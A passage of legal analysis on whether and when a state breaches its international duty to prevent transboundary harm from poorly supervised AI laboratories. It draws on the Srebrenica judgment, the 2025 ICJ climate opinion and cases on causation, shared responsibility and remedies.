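In many national legal systems, if a builder announces in March that he will not do work due in June, the customer can treat the contract as broken at once. The International Law Commission saw no equivalent in international law, apart from a rule about states that repudiate a treaty. So if A announced that it would never supervise its laboratories, B could not use this contract rule to claim a breach earlier than article 14(3) allows.

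### The Srebrenica ruling

The International Court of Justice applied article 14(3) in 2007, when it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The court said that a state can be responsible for such a failure "only if genocide was actually committed", and that the breach begins when the prohibited act begins. The duty to act arises earlier, once the state should know of a serious risk, but a state that ignores the risk is not responsible if no genocide follows.

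Applied to AI, this rule would oblige state A to act as soon as it ought to know about the model, but state B could complain only if the harm occurred. A careless government could therefore escape responsibility if, by luck, no harm followed. One defence of the rule is that a state can hardly be said to have failed to prevent something that never happened.

Whether the ruling extends beyond genocide is open to argument. The Court declined to set a rule for every duty to prevent because the content of these duties varies, which supports B. On timing, however, it relied on article 14(3) as "a general rule of the law of State responsibility" and not on anything special to the Genocide Convention. A therefore has a fairly strong argument that the Court's caution concerns what a state must do, and that the timing rule applies to every duty to prevent.

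B's best reply is that the event need not be damage. The Genocide Convention prohibits conspiracy, incitement and attempt as well as genocide itself, and the Court accepted that any of these acts could start the breach. A state could therefore be responsible for failing to prevent an attempt that killed nobody. The event depends on the rule, and under the Corfu Channel rule it would be an act contrary to another state's rights, whether or not it causes damage.

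The duty of prevention is less favourable to B, because its usual wording refers to preventing significant harm. But article 3 of the 2001 Prevention Articles also requires the state of origin at least to minimise the risk. A risk can be high before any harm occurs, so B could argue that A has already failed to minimise it. None of the decisions discussed here settles whether that argument works.

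### The wording of Trail Smelter

The Trail Smelter principle prohibits the use of territory "in such a manner as to cause injury" by fumes. Under this wording, a badly run smelter whose fumes always blew away from the border would not put Canada in breach.

The Trail Smelter tribunal had no reason to consider a smelter that had not yet caused damage, because the one at Trail had done damage for years. But it imposed limits on emissions after three years in which it had found no damage. If the company had exceeded those limits on a day when the wind carried the fumes away from the border, it would have breached the regime without causing any damage across it.

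That helps B only a little. Both governments had asked the tribunal to decide on a regime, so the limits show that states can agree to rules that someone can break without doing damage, but not that customary international law already contains such rules.

### If the duty is about effort

The opposing argument, that the duty can be breached before any damage occurs, begins with the commentary to article 2 of the State Responsibility Articles. The International Law Commission wrote there that "there is no general rule" on whether a state must have damaged another state to be responsible. For example, a state that has promised to enact a uniform law breaches that obligation by not enacting it, even if no other party has lost anything.

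The passage only partly supports B. The Commission went on to say that a state breaches some obligations as soon as it fails to act and others only if a further event occurs, and that one can tell which only from the obligation in question. B can therefore use the commentary to rebut the claim that damage is always necessary, but must still show that a state breaches the duty of prevention as soon as it fails to act.

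B would point out that the duty is an obligation of conduct. A state that takes due care is not in breach even if damage occurs, so it seems to follow that a careless state should not be excused because it was lucky. Suppose that A and C both let their laboratories release untested models. Someone uses A's model to black out a city, but the person who would have done the same with C's model is first arrested for something else. The two governments behaved identically, so it is odd to say that only A's broke the law.

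Even if the duty of prevention is judged by a state's conduct, it doesn't follow that a state can breach it before any damage occurs. National courts also judge drivers by their conduct, yet in many countries a careless driver who causes no harm has not committed the civil wrong of negligence, although the police can still fine her. International law has no police to fine states, so someone has to decide whether a breach of the duty is more like the civil wrong or the traffic offence.

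The Genocide judgment shows that a court can judge a state by its efforts and still require that the harm occur before finding a breach. The ICJ held that Serbia was in breach because it had the means to try to prevent the killings and did not use them, whether or not its best efforts would have succeeded. But the Court still required the killings to have taken place.

B's argument is stronger if A has no rules for AI laboratories at all. According to the International Law Commission, a state may breach some obligations merely by passing a law that conflicts with them, and keeping such a law in force can be a continuing breach. The duty of prevention arguably includes a separate duty to have an adequate framework of rules and inspection. If so, a government without one is much like a government that has not enacted the uniform law. The argument is harder to apply if A mishandled one particular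 model, because B's complaint is then that A failed to stop something specific.

### What the ICJ said in 2025

In its climate opinion, the ICJ said that a state which does not exercise due diligence in preventing significant environmental harm "commits an internationally wrongful act entailing its responsibility". It later explained that responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to a state, "whether the act causes harm or not". Its examples of wrongful acts include failing to regulate emissions with due diligence and failing to carry out an environmental impact assessment. A state must stop a continuing breach even if the breach has caused no harm, but it owes reparation only for damage that its wrongful act caused.

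B would rely heavily on a comparison with the 2007 Genocide judgment. The Court's 2025 explanation of when a state is responsible follows that judgment's wording closely, but omits the requirement the judgment then added, that the event must have occurred.

The omission may not mean much. The Court had already concluded that greenhouse gases had caused significant harm to the climate, so it did not have to consider a state that was careless before any harm had occurred. It also did not decide when a breach occurs. Some states had relied on articles 14 and 15 of the State Responsibility Articles to fix the date, and the Court replied that this would require assessing the particular case, which was beyond the scope of an advisory opinion. A would quote another paragraph, where the Court described the wrongful act as conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of a state's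 obligations.

The statement about acts that cause no harm was also a response to some states, which had argued that nobody could prove which country's emissions had caused which damage. The Court answered that causation matters for reparation and not for responsibility as such. Because this answer concerns responsibility in general, A can accept it and still maintain that this particular duty, like the duty to prevent genocide, is breached only if the event to be prevented occurs. Even so, the statement is B's most authoritative support, and the Court could easily have included a reservation for duties of prevention.

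Two members of the International Law Commission have since taken positions close to B's. Ridings told European legal advisers in September 2025 that failing to meet the standard of due diligence violates international law. She also asked whether this would bring back a form of responsibility based on fault, which the Commission had discarded in the State Responsibility Articles. Oyarzábal argued in July 2026 that once a rule establishes what due diligence requires, performing that conduct becomes the relevant result. On that view, A fails to achieve the result as soon as it omits the required supervision. But he also told the Commission that the relationship between due diligence and state responsibility needed more thorough treatment.

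### A mill, a road and the seabed

In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken the treaty's procedural rules but rejected Argentina's claim about pollution. The Court treated the procedural and substantive obligations as connected but separate, so breaching one did not establish a breach of the other. Argentina had asked for the mill to be dismantled, but the Court granted only a declaration of the procedural breach.

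The 2015 judgment on Costa Rica's road goes further because the obligation came from general international law. The ICJ (2015) found no evidence that Costa Rica had checked, before building, whether the road needed an impact assessment. Nicaragua could not prove significant harm, however, and the road accounted for at most about 2% of the river's sediment. Costa Rica had therefore breached its obligation to carry out an assessment but no substantive environmental obligation, according to the press release on the ICJ's *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015).

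A could use the second half of that result, where the Court dismissed the substantive claim because Nicaragua had not proved harm, even though Costa Rica had been careless about a real risk. But *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (2015) describes each country's complaint as one that the other had broken the law by causing significant harm. If that was the complaint, the Court could reject it for lack of harm without deciding whether careless construction would have been a breach on its own.

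Donoghue treated due diligence as the governing obligation throughout the life of a project. In her view, a state that does not take due care at the planning stage may be responsible even if no other state has suffered material damage. If the project later causes harm, the state has broken the same obligation, and the damage affects what it owes in reparation.

This separate opinion clearly states B's position, which would suit AI well because the planning stage corresponds to the months before a laboratory trains or releases a model. But it is one judge's view, and it concerns the environment.

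In its 2011 opinion, the seabed chamber said that under customary international law a state can be liable for breaking an obligation even if no material damage results. It described the Law of the Sea Convention's rule on sponsoring states as an exception. Under that rule, a state that sponsors a mining company is liable for damage caused by the state's failure to carry out its own responsibilities, and the chamber held that without damage there is no liability.

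The chamber relied on the Rainbow Warrior arbitration of 1990. French agents had sunk a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand in 1985, and France had agreed to keep two of them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years but let them leave early. New Zealand lost no money, but the tribunal held that France was in breach. A could fairly reply that France had broken a promise to do one definite thing, and that the case is therefore a poor guide to a duty to take reasonable care. But the chamber cited the case while discussing duties of care, so its reading of custom helps B more than the arbitration itself does.

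### Four outcomes for a state with a reckless laboratory

A may still have taken due care even if the laboratory in A releases its models without testing them. For example, A's inspectors may have ordered the laboratory to stop, and the laboratory may have concealed the release. The table gives the outcome under the duty of prevention and omits separate claims about assessment and warning.

| | No damage in B | Damage in B |
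|---|---|---|
| **A took due care** | No breach on either reading, and no remedy. | No breach on either reading. Compensation would need another legal basis. |
| **A did not take due care** | *If damage is required:* no breach, and no remedy. *If it is not:* breach. B can seek a declaration, proper supervision from now on and assurances, but no compensation. | Breach on either reading. B can seek the same remedies, plus compensation for damage that A's neglect caused. |

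If A was careless but no damage followed, A breached its duty under only one of the two readings. If damage did follow, A breached it under both, but possibly on different dates. Under one reading, A broke the law when it neglected its supervision, and under the other, when the power went out. The date could decide the case if A accepted a court's jurisdiction or joined a relevant treaty between those two events.

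To get compensation, B would have to prove not only carelessness and damage but also that proper supervision would have prevented the power cut. A might answer that the attacker could have used a similar model from another country. The ICJ denied any causal link between Serbia's conduct and the losses from the Srebrenica massacre, and *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* (Gattini, 2007) sets out to explain that part of the judgment.

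### Which reading is better supported

A state that fails to assess a serious risk fairly clearly breaches a procedural duty, whether or not harm follows. The same should be true if it fails to notify the states at risk. The ICJ ruled this way on a failure to assess in 2015, and Pulp Mills is a good example of such a procedural breach under a treaty. B would still have to persuade a court to apply these environmental duties to software, but the absence of damage should not defeat its claim.

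The substantive duty is less settled. The two judgments that decided actual disputes favour A, expressly in the Genocide case and implicitly in the road case. The 2025 opinion favours B, as do the seabed chamber's account of custom and Donoghue's opinion. B's reading is probably better, because it fits an obligation of conduct more naturally and the ICJ's most recent statement supports it. But none of these courts found a state in breach of the substantive duty without proof of harm, and a cautious court could decline to do so.

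A court might also decide that a complete lack of regulation is a breach even before any harm occurs, but require harm before finding that a state mishandled a particular model. This would help prevent constant litigation over safety rules, since B could not sue every time it disagreed with A's inspectors. It would also be easier to administer, because a judge can see whether a country has any system for supervising AI laboratories without knowing how to evaluate a model.

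Under any of these approaches, B must prove a real risk, which Costa Rica failed to do in its claim about Nicaragua's dredging. A would not breach the duty of prevention by ignoring a laboratory whose models could not seriously hurt anyone.

### A near miss

Suppose the model gets into the control system of a power station in B, and an engineer disconnects the control system ten minutes before the model would have caused a blackout. There is no blackout and nobody is hurt.

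If damage is required, A has not breached its duty to prevent significant harm. B could argue that the cost of checking its other power stations is damage. That would be difficult under the 2001 Prevention Articles, which require harm through physical consequences, and a court might regard the checks as part of running a power grid.

B would do better to rely on Corfu Channel, provided it could show what A knew. If the intrusion was contrary to B's rights, the event that A had to prevent has taken place, even without a blackout. But governments disagree about whether an intrusion that breaks nothing violates a state's sovereignty. In 2018 the British attorney general said he saw no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, while in 2019 France took a broad view of what violates its sovereignty online. B's argument would be weaker still if its firewall had kept the model out,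 because the Corfu formula, unlike the Genocide Convention, does not expressly cover attempts.

Once B reports the near miss, A can hardly argue later that a second attack was unforeseeable. B should therefore notify A even if it does not intend to bring a claim. B could also complain immediately if A had known about the intrusion and failed to warn B.

States could avoid much of this dispute by agreeing to prevent an event that comes before the damage. The International Law Commission gives the example of an obligation to prevent the publication of certain information, which may serve no purpose once the information is out. A treaty could oblige a state to prevent the publication of weights for any model that can shut down power stations. If the state carelessly let the weights be published, it would be in breach from that day, even if nobody ever used them.

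## How the duty works when many states contribute to the risk

Suppose states C and D, like state A, host laboratories that build powerful models with little supervision. State A could also argue that making its own laboratory more careful would hardly reduce the danger to state B, and that the riskiest work might move to C.

Governments have long made this argument about greenhouse gases, and the climate advisory opinions had to address it. State A may mean that it had no duty to act because acting would have achieved little, or that it owes no compensation because State B would have suffered the same damage anyway. Courts have rejected the first defence fairly firmly. The second is harder to answer, and it is a bigger problem for AI than for the climate.

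### Why A cannot wait for C and D

The Law of the Sea Convention requires states to act against marine pollution individually or jointly, "as appropriate". In *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea heard the argument that only joint action could control greenhouse gases. The tribunal agreed that states should actively pursue joint action. But it held that a state does not discharge its obligation just by taking part in global efforts, and must also act on its own where appropriate.

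The tribunal also considered an argument that the Convention's rule on pollution reaching other states could not sensibly cover gases that build up in the atmosphere for decades. It acknowledged that specifying how one state's emissions damage another would be difficult, but it considered this a problem of proving causation that did not release states from the obligation.

The ICJ came to much the same conclusion in 2025, saying that a risk of significant harm may come from the cumulative effect of what many states and private actors do, even if any one state's share is difficult to identify. States must therefore assess how their planned activities would interact with other activities. An activity that is insignificant in isolation can still trigger the duty of prevention.

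For AI, this would mean that A had to take other existing models into account when assessing its laboratory's new model. For example, the new model might only find flaws in the software that power stations use, while a model from C turns such flaws into working attacks. Neither would be especially dangerous alone, but a criminal could use them together.

The ICJ had already rejected A's argument in its 2007 Genocide judgment. It held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide even if its best efforts would have failed, partly because several states, each doing its duty, might together have prevented a genocide that none of them could have prevented alone. Without this rule, A, C and D could each excuse their neglect by pointing to the other two.

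In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court rejected the government's argument that Dutch emissions were too small to make a difference to the climate, and held that every country must do its part.

### Private emitters and private laboratories

Some states told the ICJ that they could not be responsible for climate change because private companies had produced the emissions. The ICJ replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies. It added that a state may fail to protect the climate by, for example, subsidising fossil fuels or granting licences to explore for them.

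B could use this passage to widen its complaint beyond the lack of inspections to include any subsidy or permit A gave for the laboratory's data centre. But the Court added that the wrongful act is the breach of an obligation, not the emission itself. A subsidy for a data centre is therefore not wrongful just because someone later misuses a model. B would have to show that A was careless to grant it without safeguards.

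The reasoning also protects careful governments. If A supervises its laboratory properly and C does not, A is not responsible for C's neglect, even if the total risk to B remains high.

These parts of the ICJ's opinion are probably some evidence of what governments accept. Ridings noted that many states' written statements were fairly close to what the Court eventually said. But those statements were about the climate, and a government that accepts cumulative responsibility for emissions does not necessarily accept it for software.

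The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) announced its opinion on 3 July 2025, shortly before the ICJ's. Chile and Colombia had asked about human rights in the climate emergency, so the opinion is a less direct guide to claims between governments than the ICJ's.

### More from states that can do more

A state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent significant environmental harm, so the ICJ treated a state's capabilities as a key factor in what due diligence requires. Climate treaties express a similar idea through the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share the task but some must do more. CEJIL, a human rights organisation that gave Chile and Colombia technical support, reports that the Inter-American Court also recognised this principle.

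The ICJ said that the standard depends on each state's circumstances and rises as its economy and capacity grow, rather than on a simple division between developed and developing countries. A state that lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures. But limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took capacity into account even under the rule on transboundary pollution, which does not mention capacity.

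Oyarzábal told the International Law Commission that differentiated responsibilities should play a crucial role in its general work on due diligence. If the Commission agrees, the principle could apply to AI without a special rule.

Suppose D is a small country with one foreign-owned data centre and no AI experts in its government. D could not be expected to test models as A can, but it could require the data centre to identify its customers and disconnect any customer that is attacking a hospital. The duty would require the most from the few states that host leading developers and have the resources to inspect them.

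The historical part of the climate principle is less useful for AI. Rich countries emitted much of the greenhouse gas already in the atmosphere, which is one reason to ask more of them now. A country that built many models in the past has not left behind a similar lasting danger, except where a developer published the weights of a model that people can still misuse.

### Adding up the risks

Whether A's restraint would change little depends on how much of the total risk comes from A's laboratory. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident is 0.5% for A's laboratory, 0.3% for C's and 0.2% for D's, and that an accident in one laboratory does not affect the chance of an accident in another.

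The chance that none of the three has an accident is 0.995 × 0.997 × 0.998, or about 99.0%, so the joint risk is about 1.0% a year.

| Which laboratory stops | Joint risk in a year | Joint risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| A's | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| C's | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| D's | 0.8% | 7.7% |

State A could halve the danger by itself, and even State D, which has the safest laboratory, could reduce it by about a fifth. Most countries could not make nearly as much difference to the climate, because each accounts for only a small part of global emissions. If a few states host most of the dangerous AI development, the claim that one state's restraint achieves little is usually weaker for AI than for climate change.

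A can reduce the joint risk without closing its laboratory, and the duty of prevention would not normally require A to close it. If better supervision halved the risk from A's laboratory to 0.25%, the joint risk would fall to about 0.75%.

A might answer that the work would move elsewhere. Suppose that A's laboratory stops, its engineers join C's, and the risk there doubles to 0.6%. The joint risk would then be about 0.8%, still less than before. The move would cancel the whole benefit only if C's own risk rose to about 0.8%. A would need evidence for a rise that large, and that evidence would mainly affect which measures are reasonable. It might be a good reason to inspect the laboratory instead of banning it, but not a good reason to do neither.

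The laboratories' accidents may also be connected. If all three use the same safety method, one flaw could make it fail at all of them. In the extreme case, where C's and D's accidents happen only in years when A's laboratory also has one, the joint risk is 0.5% and falls to 0.3% if A stops. A court could not just add the three figures, but A's contribution would still matter.

### Where the climate comparison fails

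Emissions from different countries mix in the atmosphere and contribute to the same warming. The ICJ said it is scientifically possible to determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present. Governments already have to report what they emit, and researchers publish estimates for individual countries.

The AI risks from different laboratories add up only as probabilities of harm. If one escaped model blacks out a city, that model may have caused all of the damage. Although A's laboratory accounted for about half of the risk before the accident, A did not necessarily cause half of the blackout. If the model came from C, A may have breached its duty of prevention without owing B any compensation.

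The reasoning in the climate opinions is therefore more useful to B before an accident than after one. Before an accident, B can argue that A must act because A contributes substantially to a serious risk, even if B does not know which laboratory will fail first. Once the city has lost power, B needs to know where the model came from and what A did wrong.

Some AI harms may accumulate more like emissions. For example, AI agents from three countries might each send a hospital's network a moderate amount of traffic, and the combined traffic might overload it. If the hospital kept good records, experts might be able to measure each country's share. A court could then borrow more from climate law than it could after an attack by a single model.

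State A would gain little by distinguishing AI from climate change, which the ICJ treated as distinctive because it results from activities in every state. AI catastrophes would usually come from a few laboratories, and a danger from one identifiable laboratory is closer to the ordinary cases of transboundary harm, in which each state has always had to answer for its own carelessness.

### Proving that A's neglect caused the damage

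To get compensation, B must prove that A's neglect caused the damage. In the climate proceedings, some participants said that causation was impossible to prove because the causes were so diffuse, and others wanted the ICJ to presume causation. The Court rejected both positions and required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage.

The Court divided the inquiry into two steps. The first is whether climate change caused a particular event or trend, such as a drought, which scientists can often answer. The second is how far the damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states, which a court must decide case by case. The Court accepted that the link is more tenuous than for a local source of pollution, but thought the existing standard was flexible enough.

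In an AI case, the first step would be to establish that a model caused the blackout, rather than a human hacker or a faulty transformer. B's engineers might be able to do this from the power station's records. The second step would be to connect the blackout to A's neglect. This could be easier than in a climate case if the records identify the model and A's regulator had ignored a clear test result. It would be much harder if the model had left no trace of its origin.

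The opinion was unanimous, but the judges attached 12 separate or joint texts to it. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf criticised the Court for dealing too abstractly with the consequences for states that had caused significant harm to the climate. The opposite concern is that courts might read "flexible" as permission to award compensation on weak evidence. That seems unlikely if they follow the Court's own cases, since the Court applied the same standard in the Genocide case and Bosnia did not meet it.

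Bosnia failed because the Court could not conclude with sufficient certainty that Serbia's compliance would have prevented the killings. Lawyers call this a but-for test because the result depends on whether the harm would have happened but for the wrongful conduct. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, distinguishes this factual question from legal causation, which requires a connection direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility.

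Whether A's lack of supervision caused the blackout depends on what would have happened if A had supervised the laboratory properly, not on what would have happened if the laboratory had never existed. If careful inspectors would also have missed the flaw, A's failure to send any did not cause the blackout. B would need to show which test the inspectors should have run, that it would probably have revealed the danger, and what A would then have done about it.

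A criminal's involvement does not necessarily break the connection. Marques argues that a state which deploys AI in a cyber operation should expect well-known attacks on the system, such as corruption of its training data. Although he is writing about a state's own operations, the same reasoning suggests that A could not call a criminal's evasion of the laboratory's safeguards unforeseeable if researchers had published the method months earlier.

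Some courts have used easier tests. In a 2024 climate case brought by older Swiss women, the European Court of Human Rights found it enough that reasonable measures could have had a "real prospect" of altering the outcome or reducing the harm. It did not require proof that the harm would have been avoided if the government had acted. This test would suit AI well, because nobody can be certain what better supervision would have achieved. But the court was deciding whether Switzerland had breached human rights, not how much one state owed another.

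In 2022 the ICJ went further for one part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's claim against Uganda. Because Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri, the Court required it to show that a particular injury there was not caused by its failure to meet its duties as an occupier. B would like A to carry a similar burden, since A controls much of the evidence. But military occupation brings special duties, and in Corfu Channel the Court refused to shift the burden of proof just because Albania controlled its own waters.

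### When either model would have been enough

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model from State A to black out a city in State B. If A's model had not been available, he would have used one from State C that is just as capable and just as badly supervised. Under a strict but-for test, A owes nothing because the blackout would have happened anyway, and C owes nothing because nobody used its model. B would get no compensation, even though both governments were careless and A's model was used to cause the damage.

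The test also fails if the criminal uses both models at once and either attack alone would have caused the blackout. Each state could then argue that its own neglect made no difference, because the attack using the other state's model would have caused the blackout anyway.

National courts have long dealt with the second problem. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire before reaching the claimant's property. The court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in causing the damage, even if the other fire might have done the same damage alone.

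Legal philosophers have developed a more exact test, under which conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. In the first example, the set consists of A's model, the criminal's plan and the weaknesses in the power grid. Together these were enough to cause the blackout, but without the model the other two would not have been. A's model is therefore a cause, even though C's could have replaced it. C's model is not a cause, because the criminal didn't use it. If the criminal had used both models, both would be causes.

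International law gives B some support. The ICJ repeated in its climate opinion that a state does not escape reparation merely because the damage had concurrent causes. This principle helps B most if the criminal used both models, and less if he used only A's, because C's model was then a possible replacement rather than a concurrent cause.

A would rely on the wording of the Genocide judgment, in which the Court asked whether the killings would in fact have been averted. That wording defeats B's claim if read literally. But the doubt in that case was whether Serbia had enough influence to stop the killings. The Court did not consider a second wrongdoer who would have caused the same harm, so a later court could reasonably use a different test for that problem.

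A should at least have to prove that C's model was a real substitute by showing that the criminal knew of it, could access it and could have carried out the attack with it. A general statement that other models were catching up would not be enough.

Timing is likely to matter, because rival firms may independently develop the same capability only a few months apart. Suppose C's laboratory released its model three months after A's. A's neglect might then have brought the blackout forward by three months, during which B's power companies could have repaired their systems. If they would have finished the repairs in time, B would have avoided the blackout but for A's neglect. If not, a court might award only the cost of suffering the damage earlier. None of the decisions discussed here settles how to calculate that cost.

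### When nobody knows which model it was

B may know that a model caused the blackout without knowing whether the model came from A, C or D. In the illustration above, A's laboratory accounts for about half of the risk, so there is about a 50% chance that its model was responsible. Even if a court had reliable figures, a 50% chance would fall well short of a "sufficiently direct and certain" link.

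In 1948 the Supreme Court of California decided a case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man. A pellet hit the man's eye, but he could not prove which hunter had fired it. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the pellet, because otherwise a man who was certainly the victim of carelessness would recover nothing.

Judge Bruno Simma proposed a similar solution for states in the Oil Platforms case of 2003. Iran and Iraq had both endangered shipping in the Persian Gulf during their war, and the United States claimed compensation from Iran. Simma drew on several national legal systems to argue that Iran could be responsible even if nobody could establish which state had caused which part of the damage. The Court rejected the American claim on other grounds, so his opinion remains one judge's view.

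B could rely on Simma if A, C and D had all been careless. His approach would be less fair if D had supervised its laboratory well, because the model might have come from that laboratory. B would do better to gather technical evidence that narrows down where the model came from, for example by comparing the attack with what each model is known to do.

### Article 47 and how much each state pays

Article 47 of the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility covers cases where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. An injured state may invoke the responsibility of each of them, but it cannot recover more than its total loss. The article leaves open whether one responsible state can recover money from another.

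Article 47 would apply if A and C ran a laboratory through a joint agency and the agency carelessly released a model. A partial precedent is Nauru's claim over phosphate mining on the island, which Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had administered together. In 1992 the ICJ allowed Nauru to proceed against Australia alone, but did not decide whether Australia would owe all or only part of the compensation.

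The article does not directly cover two governments that separately fail to supervise their own laboratories, because each commits its own wrongful act even if both contribute to the same damage. The Commission's commentary gives the example of several states that pollute the same river, where each is responsible for its own conduct according to its own obligations. The ICJ took the same approach in 2025, saying that each injured state may bring a separate claim against every state whose wrongful act damaged the climate. Under this approach, B would not have to pursue A, C and D together.

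It is less clear how much A would owe. In its commentary to article 31, the Commission wrote that a state must make good all the damage its wrongful act causes, unless some of the damage can be separated from what that state caused. Its examples include Corfu Channel, where the Court awarded Britain its full claim against Albania even though another state had apparently laid the mines. Under that rule, if a blackout costs B $900 million and A's neglect was one of the causes, B could claim the whole amount from A.

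The ICJ has since been more cautious. In the Congo case of 2022, it said that one wrongdoer may sometimes have to make full reparation, while in other situations a court should divide responsibility among several. When the ICJ quoted this passage in its climate opinion, it included only the part about division. It did not explain why, but the reason may be that scientists can measure each country's emissions. It did say that its 2022 observations were "of general import", so A would quote them. B would answer with the full passage and add that nobody can divide the damage from a blackout according to how careless each of the three governments was.

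B would get more help from the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, which André Nollkaemper and other scholars published in 2020. Under the principles, states share responsibility if their wrongful acts contribute to an indivisible injury, whether they acted together or separately. The contributions may be cumulative, as when two models are dangerous only in combination, or concurrent, as when either model alone would have caused the injury. Each state owes full reparation unless its contribution was negligible.

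This would largely solve B's problem if a criminal had used models from both A and C, but it would not make C share responsibility for an attack that used only A's model. The principles are not binding, and in places they go beyond existing law. A court that found them persuasive would still have to explain why it preferred full reparation to the division the ICJ mentioned in 2025.

### A model trained in A, run in C and used from D

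Several states may also be careless at different stages of one attack. Suppose the laboratory trains a model in A, runs it on servers in C and sells access to a customer in D. The customer uses it to disable a hospital in B on Monday. That evening, B sends C the addresses of the servers. C does nothing, and on Tuesday the customer disables a second hospital.

A may be responsible for both attacks if it carelessly failed to require tests that would have kept the model off the market. It could not defend itself by saying that C should have disconnected the servers. C would normally be responsible only for the second attack, because it did not know about the first in time to stop it. If C could have disconnected the servers within an hour, B has a strong argument that the second attack would not have happened if C had acted.

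D's responsibility depends on what its police knew and could have done. If nobody had reported the customer and the police had no reason to suspect him, D was probably not at fault. If the police had evidence on Sunday that he was preparing the attack and ignored it, D may be responsible for the damage to both hospitals.

B could therefore claim from A and perhaps D for both hospitals, and also from C for the second. It could recover each hospital's losses only once, however many governments were at fault.

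## Who can bring a claim, where, and for what remedy

Suppose state B can prove that state A carelessly failed to supervise its laboratory and that this failure caused the attack on the hospital. B must then decide what to ask for and find a way to get it from a government that may not want to cooperate.

### What A would owe

A would still have to perform the duty it breached. In its climate opinion, the ICJ gave the example that a court with jurisdiction could order a state with an inadequate climate plan to adopt a proper one. A court could similarly order A to start supervising its laboratories, but would probably let A choose how.

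A would also have to stop any continuing neglect. According to the Court, this may require a state to revoke the laws, permits and other measures that make up the wrongful act. A might have to withdraw a permit granted without a risk assessment, or repeal a law that barred its regulator from testing models. Stopping the neglect achieves much less if the laboratory has already published the model's weights.

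B could ask for assurances that A will not do the same thing again, which courts grant only if the circumstances call for them. Germany obtained a modest assurance in 2001, after Arizona executed two German brothers without telling them in time that they had a right to contact their consulate. The ICJ accepted as sufficient an American programme to inform officials about that right. To assure B, A could offer to hire a permanent team of testers and send B a yearly report on its inspections.

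If there has been damage, A owes full reparation. One form is restitution, which restores the situation that existed before the wrongful act. The ICJ suggested that in climate cases restitution might include rebuilding damaged infrastructure, so A could pay engineers to rebuild the hospital's network.

Compensation covers losses that can be measured in money, including those of B's citizens and companies. Where the evidence leaves the amount uncertain, the Court may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum within the range the evidence suggests. It did so in 2022, ordering Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million. The Congo had claimed more than $11 billion.

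An AI catastrophe could cost more than A's government could pay. The International Law Commission is studying compensation as a separate topic, and in July 2026 it debated the first report by its special rapporteur, Mārtiņš Paparinskis, who proposed a safeguard against crippling awards. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, Oyarzábal (2026) supported the idea, mainly because he thinks fear of huge awards to foreign investors discourages governments from regulating. For AI, a limit might instead discourage regulation, since the prospect of a huge award gives governments a reason to regulate laboratories. But without a limit, A's taxpayers could spend decades paying for a few officials' decision.

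The last form of reparation is satisfaction, such as an apology, a public acknowledgement or a court's declaration that A broke the law. Albania received only a declaration for the British minesweeping in Corfu Channel. A public acknowledgement of what A's regulator had known about the model might be more useful to B, because other hospitals could then check their networks.

### Who may complain

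The hospital cannot take A to the ICJ, where only states can be parties. B would claim as an injured state, after giving A notice. If the hospital is private and B claims only for the hospital's losses, A may object that the hospital should first have used any effective remedy in A's courts. The objection is weaker if B complains mainly that A violated B's own rights.

B may prefer to say nothing, perhaps because it depends on A for trade or military protection. Another state could then complain only if A had broken an obligation erga omnes, a duty owed to the international community as a whole. In 1970 the ICJ gave the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination as examples.

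An uninjured state can demand that A stop the breach and give assurances. It cannot claim compensation for itself, but under the climate opinion it can demand that A compensate B. In 2001 the International Law Commission acknowledged that the right to demand compensation for another state went somewhat beyond existing law. In *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*, Jackson and Paddeu (2026) note that the ICJ adopted this right without citing any state practice, and ask how the money would reach the victims.

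This wider right to complain would be most valuable before a catastrophe, when no state has suffered any damage. It is disputed whether a state can breach its duty of prevention before damage occurs, but if it can, any government could demand that state A begin supervising its laboratories.

### Would an AI catastrophe qualify?

The ICJ's 2025 opinion lists "the obligation to prevent significant transboundary harm under customary international law" among the obligations erga omnes. B's lawyers would quote this phrase, which, taken alone, could cover harm from AI.

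In context it probably doesn't. The sentence concerns protecting the climate system and the rest of the environment from greenhouse gases. The Court reasoned that all states have a common interest in global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas, and a hospital's network is not part of those commons.

Duties concerning AI might still qualify under the Court's older reasoning. As Jackson and Paddeu reconstruct it, the Court first looked for a common interest and then for a further factor, which might be the importance of the rights involved or the fact that a state cannot perform the obligation towards one country at a time. A duty to prevent an engineered pandemic fits both criteria well, because lives in every country are at stake and A cannot protect B while leaving C exposed. A duty to prevent the attack on the hospital fits poorly, because B is the obvious victim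 and can complain for itself.

A court could therefore treat the duty as erga omnes for worldwide catastrophes but not for smaller attacks. The objection is that this reasoning has no clear limit. Jackson and Paddeu quote the jurist James Crawford, who asked which international obligations do not in some sense protect a collective interest. A financial crash can also hurt every country, yet few governments would accept that any state may sue another over its banking rules. Apart from general remarks in 1970, the ICJ had before 2025 recognised collective obligations in cases between states only where they came from treaties, and no comparable treaty requires states to supervise AI laboratories.

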